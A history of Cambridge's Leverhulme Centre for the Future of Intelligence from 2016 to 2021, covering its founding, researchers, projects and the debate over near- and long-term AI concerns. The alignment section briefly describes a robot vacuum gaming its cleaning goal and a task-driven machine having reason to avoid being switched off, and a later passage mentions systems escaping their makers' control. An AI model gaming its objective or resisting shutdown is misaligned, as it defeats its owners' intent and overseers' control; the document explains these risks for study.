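# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, 2016 to 2021

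## How the centre was founded and what it was for

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened on 19 October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. At first it had partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The philosopher Huw Price was its Academic Director for the first five years, and Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, managed it as Executive Director.

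The founders wanted one institution to study both the harm that existing AI could do and the dangers of machines far more capable than any that existed in 2016. At the time, mostly different people studied the two subjects, and they did not always think well of each other's work.

### Near-term, long-term and existential

Near-term issues are problems with AI systems that exist now or soon will. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a later paper by Cave and his Cambridge colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives privacy and algorithmic bias as examples. A program that sorts job applications is biased in this sense if it marks down women because it learned from the records of a firm that seldom hired them. Self-driving car crashes and weapons that pick their own targets are also near-term issues.

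Long-term issues are those people expect from much more advanced AI, especially systems that outdo humans at nearly everything, which writers on the subject call superintelligence. Some also use "long-term" for any very long-lasting effect of AI, whatever kind of machine causes it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Some long-term issues are not existential risks, such as how people would find a purpose in life if machines did all the work.

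AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) borrows a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dirt container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again, following its instructions perfectly without giving its owner the clean floor they wanted. The same kind of failure might be serious in a powerful system, partly because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. A machine that chooses whatever actions best complete its task also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice, because it can't complete the task while it is off.

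### From Puerto Rico to the Leverhulme grant

An Australian National University notice, *Philosophy, AI, and our Responsibility to the Future*, traces CFI back to a chance meeting in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. The meeting first led to another Cambridge institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Price founded in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

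Few people then worried about advanced AI. In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained in a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on it. CSER was one of the institutes they named, and Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on its advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014).

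The subject became much more respectable in early January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped set up, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn and CSER helped support the meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared outside the meeting without permission. The programme ranged from jobs and legal liability to whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves, was science or fiction. Elon Musk and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind attended. The group photograph also shows Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Russell, Nick Bostrom, Murray Shanahan and Margaret Boden, all of whom would have a part in CFI.

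An open letter followed, calling for research on AI that is robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories, and the total later passed 8,000. The paper by Russell and colleagues, which people came to call the Puerto Rico agenda, is the list of research topics that accompanied the letter. Its short-term half covers unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy and the law on self-driving cars, and then four technical problems: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (checking that the specification was the right one), security and control. The long-term half uses the same four headings. The robot vacuum cleaner, in the short-term half, is an example of a failure of validity. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal would be another, with much more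 serious consequences.

Russell and colleagues defend the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes against fire even if they think a fire is unlikely, and in the same way a small chance of human-level AI would justify a modest investment in making it safe. The argument is careful and supports a modest conclusion, but it gives no guidance on how to divide money between the two halves, which a funder or donor has to decide.

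Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then CSER's Executive Director, went further in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written a few weeks after the conference. He reported that most experts put human-level AI at least decades away, and he thought society would need all of that time. He proposed starting with the current problems of how to design systems that people can understand and control, and how to adapt laws and economies to them. On this view, near-term work is preparation for the long term, so nobody has to choose between them.

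Money for such a programme became available almost at once. The Leverhulme Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) announced a competition for new research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years, and asked for bold, "disruptive" ideas. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues developed a bid at CSER, with help from Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. The bid was one of four winners. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) reported that the other three centres would work on forensic science, the design of new materials and climate change.

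Cambridge announced the grant on 3 December 2015. It was modest, at about a million pounds a year for work at four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected it to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts and thought its length as important as its size, because ten years of secure funding might persuade able people that they could make a career in the field.

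### What the founders promised

That December statement also contains the founders' plainest account of CFI's purpose. The new centre would build on the Puerto Rico agenda and have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", but its remit would be broader than CSER's work on AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh described as focused on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. He gave autonomous weapons as the one example of a near-term problem that CFI would take up, and did not mention bias or privacy.

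He was writing for readers who already cared about AI risk. The statement opens with praise for a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. The news also appeared on the movement's online forum, under the title *New Leverhulme Centre on the future of AI*. The Trust had the same emphasis, telling its own readers that CFI would create a research field on the "long-term impacts" of AI.

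Ten months later the emphasis had shifted. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2016) on the eve of the launch presented CFI as the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". It said the first projects would cover the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effect of AI on democracy, none of which is mainly about superintelligence. But alignment remained on the agenda. Price put it first among his examples of the centre's technical work in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an account he wrote for fellow philosophers of science. The December statement and the launch notice are compatible, since a centre can have a main focus and still work on many other things. But only the December statement, taken at its word, gives reason to expect that most of the effort would go into making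 advanced AI safe.

CSER studies a range of threats to humanity's future, including climate change, disease, war and new technology. CFI studied only AI, but covered all aspects of it, including how it might benefit people. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) described CFI as a stand-alone centre that would collaborate extensively with CSER, its parent. The two were closely linked in practice. Price was academic director of both, according to the author note in his *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016), which is about the coming age of intelligent machines.

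### The people who ran it

Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. His Deputy Director, Zoubin Ghahramani, was Professor of Information Engineering there and worked on machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data. Ó hÉigeartaigh had said in December that the first priority was to hire a "world-class Executive Director", and in July 2016 the university announced that Cave had joined. According to the University of Cambridge's *Stephen Cave*, he had taken a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade in the Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat. This background suited a centre that meant to talk to governments. CFI was based in the School of Arts and Humanities, which is unusual for a centre on AI.

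The partner groups at the other universities were called spokes. Bostrom led the one at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other to spread the idea that advanced AI might destroy humanity. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) quoted him as hoping to use the money to expand his institute's own research. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, led the spoke at Imperial, and Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, led the one at Berkeley. All three had thought hard about superhuman machines so, judging by their leaders, the spokes seemed more focused on the long term than the Cambridge hub.

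### The launch speeches

The centre opened during a dispute over superintelligence. Two weeks before the launch, Seth Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many AI researchers strongly objected to the new talk of it, because no existing system came close and existing systems were already causing problems. He quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

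Hawking (2016) opened *LCFI Launch* by joking that people spend a great deal of time on history, which is mostly "the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He then gave a short argument.

Hawking saw "no deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can, and concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. His premise supports the first conclusion, but the second also requires that the human brain fall short of what is physically possible. Hawking and his co-authors had argued this in the 2014 newspaper article, writing that no law of physics stops particles from being arranged so that they compute better than brains do. The University of Cambridge's launch press release, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, gave the simpler reason that brains have limited memory and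 run on slow chemistry. These arguments don't establish when computers would match or exceed human intelligence. As evidence of the pace of change, Hawking cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory at the board game Go and the sums that investors were putting in.

He then said that AI might help repair the damage industrialisation had done to the natural world, and that people would surely use it to end disease and poverty. The dangers he listed were autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and great disruption to the economy. Finally, he said that AI could one day develop a will of its own, in conflict with ours.

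The first three are dangers from people who use AI, or from markets that adopt it, and none of them requires a machine as clever as a human. The last is a danger from the AI itself. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors had placed weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and superhuman machines further off. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". At the launch, only the words "in the future" separated the last danger from the rest. This suited a centre that meant to study all four, but it obscured how much Hawking's conclusion depended on the last one. He ended by calling powerful AI either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and a machine that nobody could control might be the worst, while economic disruption hardly would be.

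A "will of its own" also misdescribes that danger, since it suggests a machine that wakes up and rebels. The vacuum cleaner has no will, but it still does the wrong thing. Cave chose better words on the day, telling the news agency AFP that the task was to give intelligent systems "goals aligned with human values" (Guihaire, 2016, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*).

Margaret Boden, who had studied AI and the mind for decades at the University of Sussex and sat on CFI's advisory board, also spoke at the launch. She called AI "hugely exciting", since it could help with social problems and had advanced the sciences of mind and life. "But it has limitations," she said, "which present grave dangers given uncritical use." Such dangers arise when users overestimate what a machine can do, as when a doctor trusts a diagnostic program in a case it cannot handle. Better-informed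 users would reduce that danger, but they would be little help against the last one Hawking named, a machine that outwits everyone.

Boden did not reject Hawking's premise. She thought human-like general intelligence was possible in principle but did not expect it within a century, according to Chace's *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, an account of a lecture she gave at CSER. In 2017 she told Silicon Republic, in *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, that forecasts of 2030 were "nonsense". AI has since advanced much faster than she expected. But her point about uncritical use does not depend on the timetable, and it applies to any system that people trust too much.

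Once he had the job, Cave's worries were closer to hers than to Hawking's. In *AI*, an interview from the following March, Armstrong (2017) asked him what might go wrong. Cave answered that he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He feared that people would come to depend on AI and lose their skills, as family doctors might if they only typed symptoms into a computer, and that prosperous societies might be left without meaningful work. He also feared a public revolt against AI, like the one against genetically modified crops, which would deprive people of its benefits. He thought such a revolt was "as big a risk as the risks from the technologies themselves".

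## What its researchers worked on

CFI started with a set of separate projects. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed six from the centre's new website, on the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, value alignment, the different kinds of intelligence, the role of values in the science of intelligence, and whether AI systems could be agents or persons. Other early projects covered trust and transparency, politics and democracy, and "horizon-scanning", which meant mapping possible breakthroughs in AI and their social consequences.

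The value alignment project came closest to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised in December 2015. It aimed to design methods to prevent AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values, according to the Centre's *Completed Projects*. The trust and transparency project took up a related problem in systems already in use. Its researchers tried to understand how AI systems reach their decisions, when people can trust them and when they may fail, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency*. This is especially hard for neural networks, programs that learn from examples and whose workings a person can't follow step by step. A solution would help doctors who doubt a program's reading of a scan, and engineers who want to check the goals of a far more capable system.

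Three of the project leaders finished in March 2020, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) came to organise its work in larger programmes, of which it later listed five. Kinds of Intelligence kept its old name. Judging by their stated aims, AI: Trust and Society took over the questions about fairness, accountability and democracy, and AI: Futures and Responsibility took over those about the safety of advanced AI. AI: Narratives and Justice studied the culture around AI, and AI: Innovation and Praxis studied how people create AI and use it in creative work. Long-term safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had put at the centre's "core", was the main subject of one of the five programmes, though this doesn't show how CFI divided its money.

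### Tests borrowed from animals

By 2019 computer programs could beat people at Go and at the video game StarCraft II. But these programs had practised on much the same game they later played, so their victories didn't show how they would cope with anything new. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, turned to the study of animal minds for better tests. Psychologists in that field usually put food somewhere awkward and watch how the animal tries to get it.

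Researchers at Cambridge, Imperial and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, including Shanahan, built a simulated arena with wooden walls. The AI agent is a ball that can roll forwards or backwards and turn. It receives images from a single camera and a reading of its own speed. It earns points by touching food, and in most tests its score drops slightly with every time step.

One of the tests, which psychologists have given to many species, uses a transparent cylinder:

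1. The experimenter puts food inside the cylinder and turns it so that the open ends face sideways.
2. The animal, or the agent, can see the food through the wall, but the direct route is blocked.
3. To get the food it must first move away from it, go round to an open end and enter.
4. The agent passes if its points exceed a set threshold when the test ends, which usually means that it has collected all the food it could.

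The test is meant to expose the limits of crude programs, such as one the organisers wrote that compared the colours on the left and right of the picture, then steered towards food and away from anything harmful. It passed more than half of the introductory tests but failed every test in the category with the cylinders and other barriers, because it had no way of going round obstacles.

The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, used 900 tests in 12 categories, made up of 300 tasks in three slightly different versions each. According to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), 60 teams spent four months training agents. They could build any practice arenas they liked, but the tests stayed secret, and a team that submitted an agent learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

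The highest score in any category was 88 per cent, on simple Y-shaped mazes. The best scores elsewhere were 31 per cent on cylinders and barriers, 26 per cent on tests where food moved out of sight, and under 10 per cent on tests where the agent had to use an object as a tool, such as by pushing a box. The Animal-AI Olympics results page separates the cylinders from the other barriers. One agent passed seven of the nine cylinder tests, some of which used opaque cylinders, but no agent passed more than 12 of the 36 detour tests, so the agent that did best on cylinders had not learned to go round obstacles in general.

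On tests with raised or falling food, the agents that beat the crude program overall scored 31 per cent on average, while the crude program scored 41. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents, they found that many ignored food in the top half of the picture, presumably because they had trained with food on the ground. Those failures reflect a gap in training and show little about whether an agent could predict where things fall. Researchers could not assume that the agents recognised food wherever it appeared, in the way that a psychologist can assume a hungry monkey recognises a grape. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents coped badly with new situations, but weaker evidence about any particular mental skill.

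The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, trained his agent by trial and error, watched what it did, and changed the practice arenas and rewards accordingly. For example, he gave it a small bonus for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. So some of the agent's success came from Makoviichuk's good guess about what the tests would require.

McGill, Beyret and Halina (2019) wrote in *Challenge Accepted* that the competition aimed to compare animals and AI directly. The competition itself tested no animals, and Crosby and colleagues were still working on that comparison when they published the results. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best of the 2019 entries did significantly worse than a human child on everything except retrieving food, judging quantities and coping when the lights went out. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, later ran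 newer agents on the same 900 tests, which are now public and so easier to prepare for.

Crosby and colleagues meant the tests both to measure progress in AI and to guide research. The tests could help give early warning of more general AI systems and could also help people build such systems sooner, but they don't make a system safe.

### Stories and the public

Cave and his CFI colleague Kanta Dihal studied what people expect of AI and the stories behind those expectations. They sorted stories about intelligent machines from English-speaking Western countries into four hopes, each paired with a fear. One pair is the hope that machines will free people from drudgery and the fear that they will leave people with nothing to do.

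Cave and Dihal then put these ideas to the British public with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* reports their online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Only the 85 per cent who had heard of AI answered the remaining questions. Asked to describe AI to a friend, 42 per cent of those who replied mentioned computers that think, learn or decide, and 25 per cent mentioned robots.

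The survey then presented eight short statements. People rated each from 1 to 10, once for how concerned or excited it made them and once for how likely they thought it was. The table counts only strong answers, meaning 8 to 10 for "excited" and "likely" and 1 to 3 for "concerned".

| Statement about what AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
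| Ease: make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Immortality: let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Gratification: become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
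| Dominance: strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only two statements excited more people than they worried. Two of the supposed hopes, the perfect friend and the stronger army, worried more people than they excited. About 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

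The wording of the statements limits what some of these figures can show. Cave and colleagues admit that the statement on obsolescence mixed up jobs with relationships, and that relationships belonged under alienation. The statement on uprising has a similar fault. It mentions computers becoming more powerful but not turning on anyone, so the 30 per cent who thought it likely may not have had a revolt in mind.

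The survey also doesn't show that stories caused the anxiety. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, which Cave and colleagues call too few to support a conclusion. The survey does establish that the anxiety existed, and it has lasted. In a later UK government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, "scary" is still a common word for AI, and a growing share of the public expects it to do society more harm than good.

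Cave and colleagues thought misplaced fears could do harm in two ways. Such fears could keep people from accepting useful systems, such as those that improve medical diagnosis, a danger Cave had compared in 2017 to the revolt against genetically modified crops. And people who picture AI as an armed robot may overlook a biased algorithm. A donor worried about extinction might answer that the robot misrepresents a real danger, and that the public needs a better picture of it.

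### Whittlestone on principles and openness

Jess Whittlestone, who did much of CFI's work on ethics and policy, began working on AI policy in 2018, according to TIME. She had studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and taken a doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick. According to CFI, she had also advised government departments on their use of evidence while at the Behavioural Insights Team. A profile on the effective altruism movement's website lists her earlier work helping to develop the coaching and research of 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the movement.

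Companies, governments and professional bodies were then publishing many lists of ethical principles for AI. They largely agreed that AI should serve the common good and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argued that this agreement was easy because it committed people to so little. Almost anyone can endorse "the benefit of humanity". People also mean different things by "fairness", and the principles conflict with one another in practice.

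Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that researchers directly study "tensions", by which they meant "any conflict, whether apparent, contingent or fundamental, between important values or goals". Their example came from a House of Lords committee, which had declared it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Some programs diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain their decisions, so a hospital that obeyed the committee would have to give up the better diagnosis.

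The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, commissioned a longer treatment to inform the strategy of its new Ada Lovelace Institute. For this roadmap, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, reviewed over 100 academic papers and held three workshops. They found that researchers lacked clear concepts, paid too little attention to tensions, and had too little evidence about what the technology was doing and what different groups of people thought of it. They then picked out four tensions as central:

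- accurate predictions against fair and equal treatment;
- personalised services against solidarity between citizens;
- better services against people's control over their own data;
- the convenience of automation against human skill and dignity.

To illustrate the first, they imagine a court system that uses an algorithm to estimate which defendants will reoffend. The algorithm is accurate on average, but among people who would not reoffend, it labels black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

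A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in the first group would reoffend and 200 in the second. In both groups, the algorithm labels 80 per cent of the future reoffenders high-risk, and 80 per cent of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. But in the first group it wrongly labels 100 of the 500 people who would not reoffend, or 20 per cent, and in the second it wrongly labels 40 of 800, or 5 per cent. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to stay in jail because of the label if they are in the first group.

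The court could equalise those two rates by labelling another 120 harmless people in the second group. Then only half the people with the label in that group would reoffend, compared with 80 per cent in the first, so a judge would be wrong to treat the label the same way in both groups. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect algorithm can equalise the share of reoffenders it catches, the share of harmless people it labels, and the share of labelled people who reoffend all at once, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

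The roadmap distinguishes true dilemmas of this kind from tensions that better technology or policy could remove. The imagined court also faces a tension that policy could remove. Its algorithm is a trade secret, so defendants can't challenge it, but the court could refuse to buy secret algorithms.

Whittlestone and colleagues don't say how to settle the dilemmas, beyond calling for a political process with extensive public involvement. Like a list of principles, a list of tensions can't settle a case, but it does make clear what somebody has to decide. Cave was more direct about the politics in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, warning that principles could distract from "measures with real bite, like regulation".

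The roadmap was deliberately limited to short- and medium-term issues. A footnote refers readers interested in advanced AI to Bostrom's institute at Oxford and suggests studying how the two sets of priorities are related.

Whittlestone's next subject involved both. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear of misuse. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a bid for publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. They traced most of the dispute to three kinds of belief:

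- **Risks.** Published research can help criminals, but secrecy can concentrate power in a few rich laboratories.
- **Efficacy.** Holding something back achieves little if another group will soon release it anyway. It achieves more if defenders use the delay to prepare, as they do in computer security.
- **Future needs.** If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, researchers should start working out rules for publication now, even if current systems don't need them.

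The last of these matters most for the dispute between near-term and long-term work. Someone could think GPT-2 was harmless and still want OpenAI to practise caution with it, because laboratories would need the habit later. But the argument depends on when dangerous systems will arrive, and Whittlestone and Ovadya grant that early rules are worth less if such systems are a long way off.

They also wanted people to stop treating publication as all or nothing. A laboratory can choose what to release, when, and to whom. It might, for example, describe a method but withhold the trained program, or show its work first to people who could build defences. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a companion paper by the same pair, discusses these choices for research on machine-made media. Whittlestone and Ovadya didn't say which choice was right for any particular system. They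 recognised that a company could use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping its discoveries to itself, so they wanted established processes and institutions to govern such decisions.

CFI's researchers had some success reaching the officials who might build such institutions. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits them with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body founded in 2018. The university has an interest in promoting its own research, but the page also quotes Cora Govett, a civil servant involved in setting up the body, who said Cave had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work.

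### The joint programme with CSER

AI: Futures and Responsibility was the part of CFI most clearly concerned with the long term. CFI ran it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It was active by April 2021, when CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021) linked to its website. Ó hÉigeartaigh directed it and Whittlestone was his deputy.

According to its website, AI: Futures and Responsibility aims to shape the long-term impacts of AI so that they are "safe and beneficial for humanity". Its researchers first try to understand how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways. They then look for measures that would do good across many possible futures, since nobody knows which will happen. They work with governments and companies to get these measures adopted.

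The programme was about the distant future, but its researchers also worked on current law, because rules for existing systems might still apply to much more capable ones, or at least give regulators some practice. In 2021 Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin and three others wrote a comment on the European Union's proposed regulation of AI. None of this was technical work on alignment, and its value depended on whether officials took the advice and whether the rules would still suit later systems.

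### After 2021

Price's term as Academic Director ended in 2021. He no longer holds the Bertrand Russell chair either, but CFI's archive lists him as "Founder and Strategy Group Chair".

Whittlestone probably left in the same year. She moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank founded in 2020 to help governments prepare for extreme risks, and became its head of AI policy. She took the extreme risks of AI seriously but wanted to stay independent of the industry. A 2023 TIME profile described her as fitting neither of the usual camps: people who doubt the power of AI and distrust the companies, and people who expect AI to transform history and think the companies mean well.

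Cave is now CFI's Academic Director, and Rachel Adams is its Executive Director as of 2026. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance to promote fairer and more inclusive control of AI. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, Cave also co-directs that institute, a Cambridge body that now includes CFI and CSER. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* still lists Imperial and Berkeley as spokes, but no longer lists Oxford.

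## The case for studying near-term and long-term issues together

In January 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published a two-page article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which argued for combining the two kinds of work. They wrote that many people mistakenly saw the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected. They held that each kind of work can help with the other, so a researcher who cared only about superintelligence would still have good reason to follow the work on bias and privacy.

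### How present choices could affect the distant future

Technology often shows path dependence, where early choices limit later ones. Typists still use a keyboard laid out for nineteenth-century typewriters because so many people have already learned it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that future decisions about AI might likewise be "heavily constrained by decisions made now". Price later quoted this sentence with approval in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

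Oliver Habryka disagreed with the article but described its main examples in his review for the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund within effective altruism (*August 2019*, 2019). One example concerns explainability, the extent to which people can understand a system's decisions. If regulators required explainability, more money would go to transparent systems, and developers might neglect powerful but opaque techniques. If advanced AI later grew out of the transparent methods, its makers could more easily check what it was doing.

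Norms and institutions can also outlast the problem that prompted them. A firm precedent that only a human may decide to kill could steer military AI towards helping soldiers instead of replacing them. A government that expects self-driving lorries to put drivers out of work can also prepare early by setting up retraining.

The article also describes how people who work on current problems could benefit from long-term researchers' experience of forecasting and planning for contingencies. A city buying cameras to find stolen cars, for instance, might ask what a later government could do with the same cameras and much better software.

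### Four scales instead of two camps

Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that writers used them inconsistently. One writer had defined near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The paper proposed four separate scales, which the table defines and applies to AI surveillance.

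| Scale | What it measures | Where AI surveillance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI is | Near the present end, since software that recognises faces already exists |
| Impacts | How far into the future the effects reach | Anywhere from a wrongful arrest tomorrow to a dictatorship that lasts for generations |
| Certainty | How well people understand the effects | High for loss of privacy, low for a lasting dictatorship |
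| Extremity | How large the effects are | Anywhere from one person wrongly stopped to a whole population under control |

Someone who had to label surveillance either near-term or long-term would probably call it near-term, because the technology exists. Researchers who worry about lasting disasters might then never study it. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared this kind of neglect. Both said their own research mainly concerned the medium- and long-term effects of AI not much more advanced than today's, and they described CFI as covering a much wider range.

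The scales also help show what people are arguing about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument doesn't assume it will come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men really disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet, and how important that work was. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, made that disagreement explicit when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

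Issues that rank high on extremity often rank low on certainty, since the largest possible disasters tend to be the least understood. The scales provide no way to weigh one against the other. Two people could place surveillance at the same points on all four scales and still disagree about how much money it deserves, because one prioritises the worst-off people alive today and the other cares as much about future generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised this and asked researchers to state such beliefs openly.

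### Calling AI development a race

Talk of an AI race is a good test of the argument because it is happening now and its worst effects might come much later. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk was becoming more common and reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers, and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

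They examined the dangers of an actual race and of the story that there is one. The dangers included a temptation to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. The story could do harm even if there were no race. Suppose two laboratories each plan to test a new system for six months, and neither is in a hurry. Newspapers keep reporting a race, so the first laboratory assumes that the second will skip its tests and cuts its own to one month. The second hears of this and does the same. The two are now racing, although neither wanted to. The lost testing matters little if the system recommends films, but it might lead to a catastrophe if the system could escape its makers' control.

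Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI, ones that would encourage cooperation. Their paper shared the Best Paper Award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, according to CSER's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Hagendorff repeated the argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), writing that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely.

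Politicians have since used the race as a reason to regulate less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the US senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to beat China by innovating faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh later co-wrote a study of how the story of an AI race spread, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on it.

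These later events fit the 2018 warning, but they don't prove that talk of a race weakened the rules. A politician who already disliked regulation could use the race as an excuse. Better language also has limited effect on a real race, since two countries that distrust each other won't slow down just because academics have stopped using the word.

### The grant to Whittlestone

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $75,080 for Whittlestone's research on the links between short- and long-term AI policy. The grant, the largest of 13 in that round, paid her salary at CFI for a year. She planned to spend about 30 per cent of her time studying machine learning.

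Her application distinguished two ways a current problem could have long-term consequences. It might lead directly to an extreme outcome, as automated surveillance might lead to authoritarian rule, or it might leave society less able to deal with other dangers, as disinformation would if it stopped people from making sound decisions together. She thought the timing was good because many countries were writing AI strategies, and she said there was very little rigorous thinking about how to do current policy work with the long term in mind.

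The fund's managers supported her mainly because they knew and trusted her from her earlier work in effective altruism. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, said they were "more hesitant about CFI's work". He admired her blog and liked that her paper on ethical principles gave concrete examples of values in conflict. But he disliked her use of bioethics as a model. He thought bioethicists had burdened medicine with obstructive ethics boards, and he feared that AI ethicists would end up in a similar fight with machine learning researchers. He also said he would be unable to judge her work if she turned mainly to influencing public debate.

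The grant is therefore good evidence that these funders valued Whittlestone, but it doesn't show that they accepted her centre's argument. Habryka attached a long criticism of the bridging article, worrying that CFI and CSER's efforts to reconcile the two sides "may have net-negative consequences".

### What counts as long-term

Habryka objected first to the article's definition. Its examples of long-term concerns were widespread job losses, AI beyond human control, and humanity's place in a world with intelligent machines. He thought job losses did not belong with the other two, where human survival might be at stake. Tegmark, whom the article cites, treats unemployment as a short-term concern. Yet Habryka found that the article's concrete cases all resembled job losses, and none represented what worried Bostrom or Tegmark.

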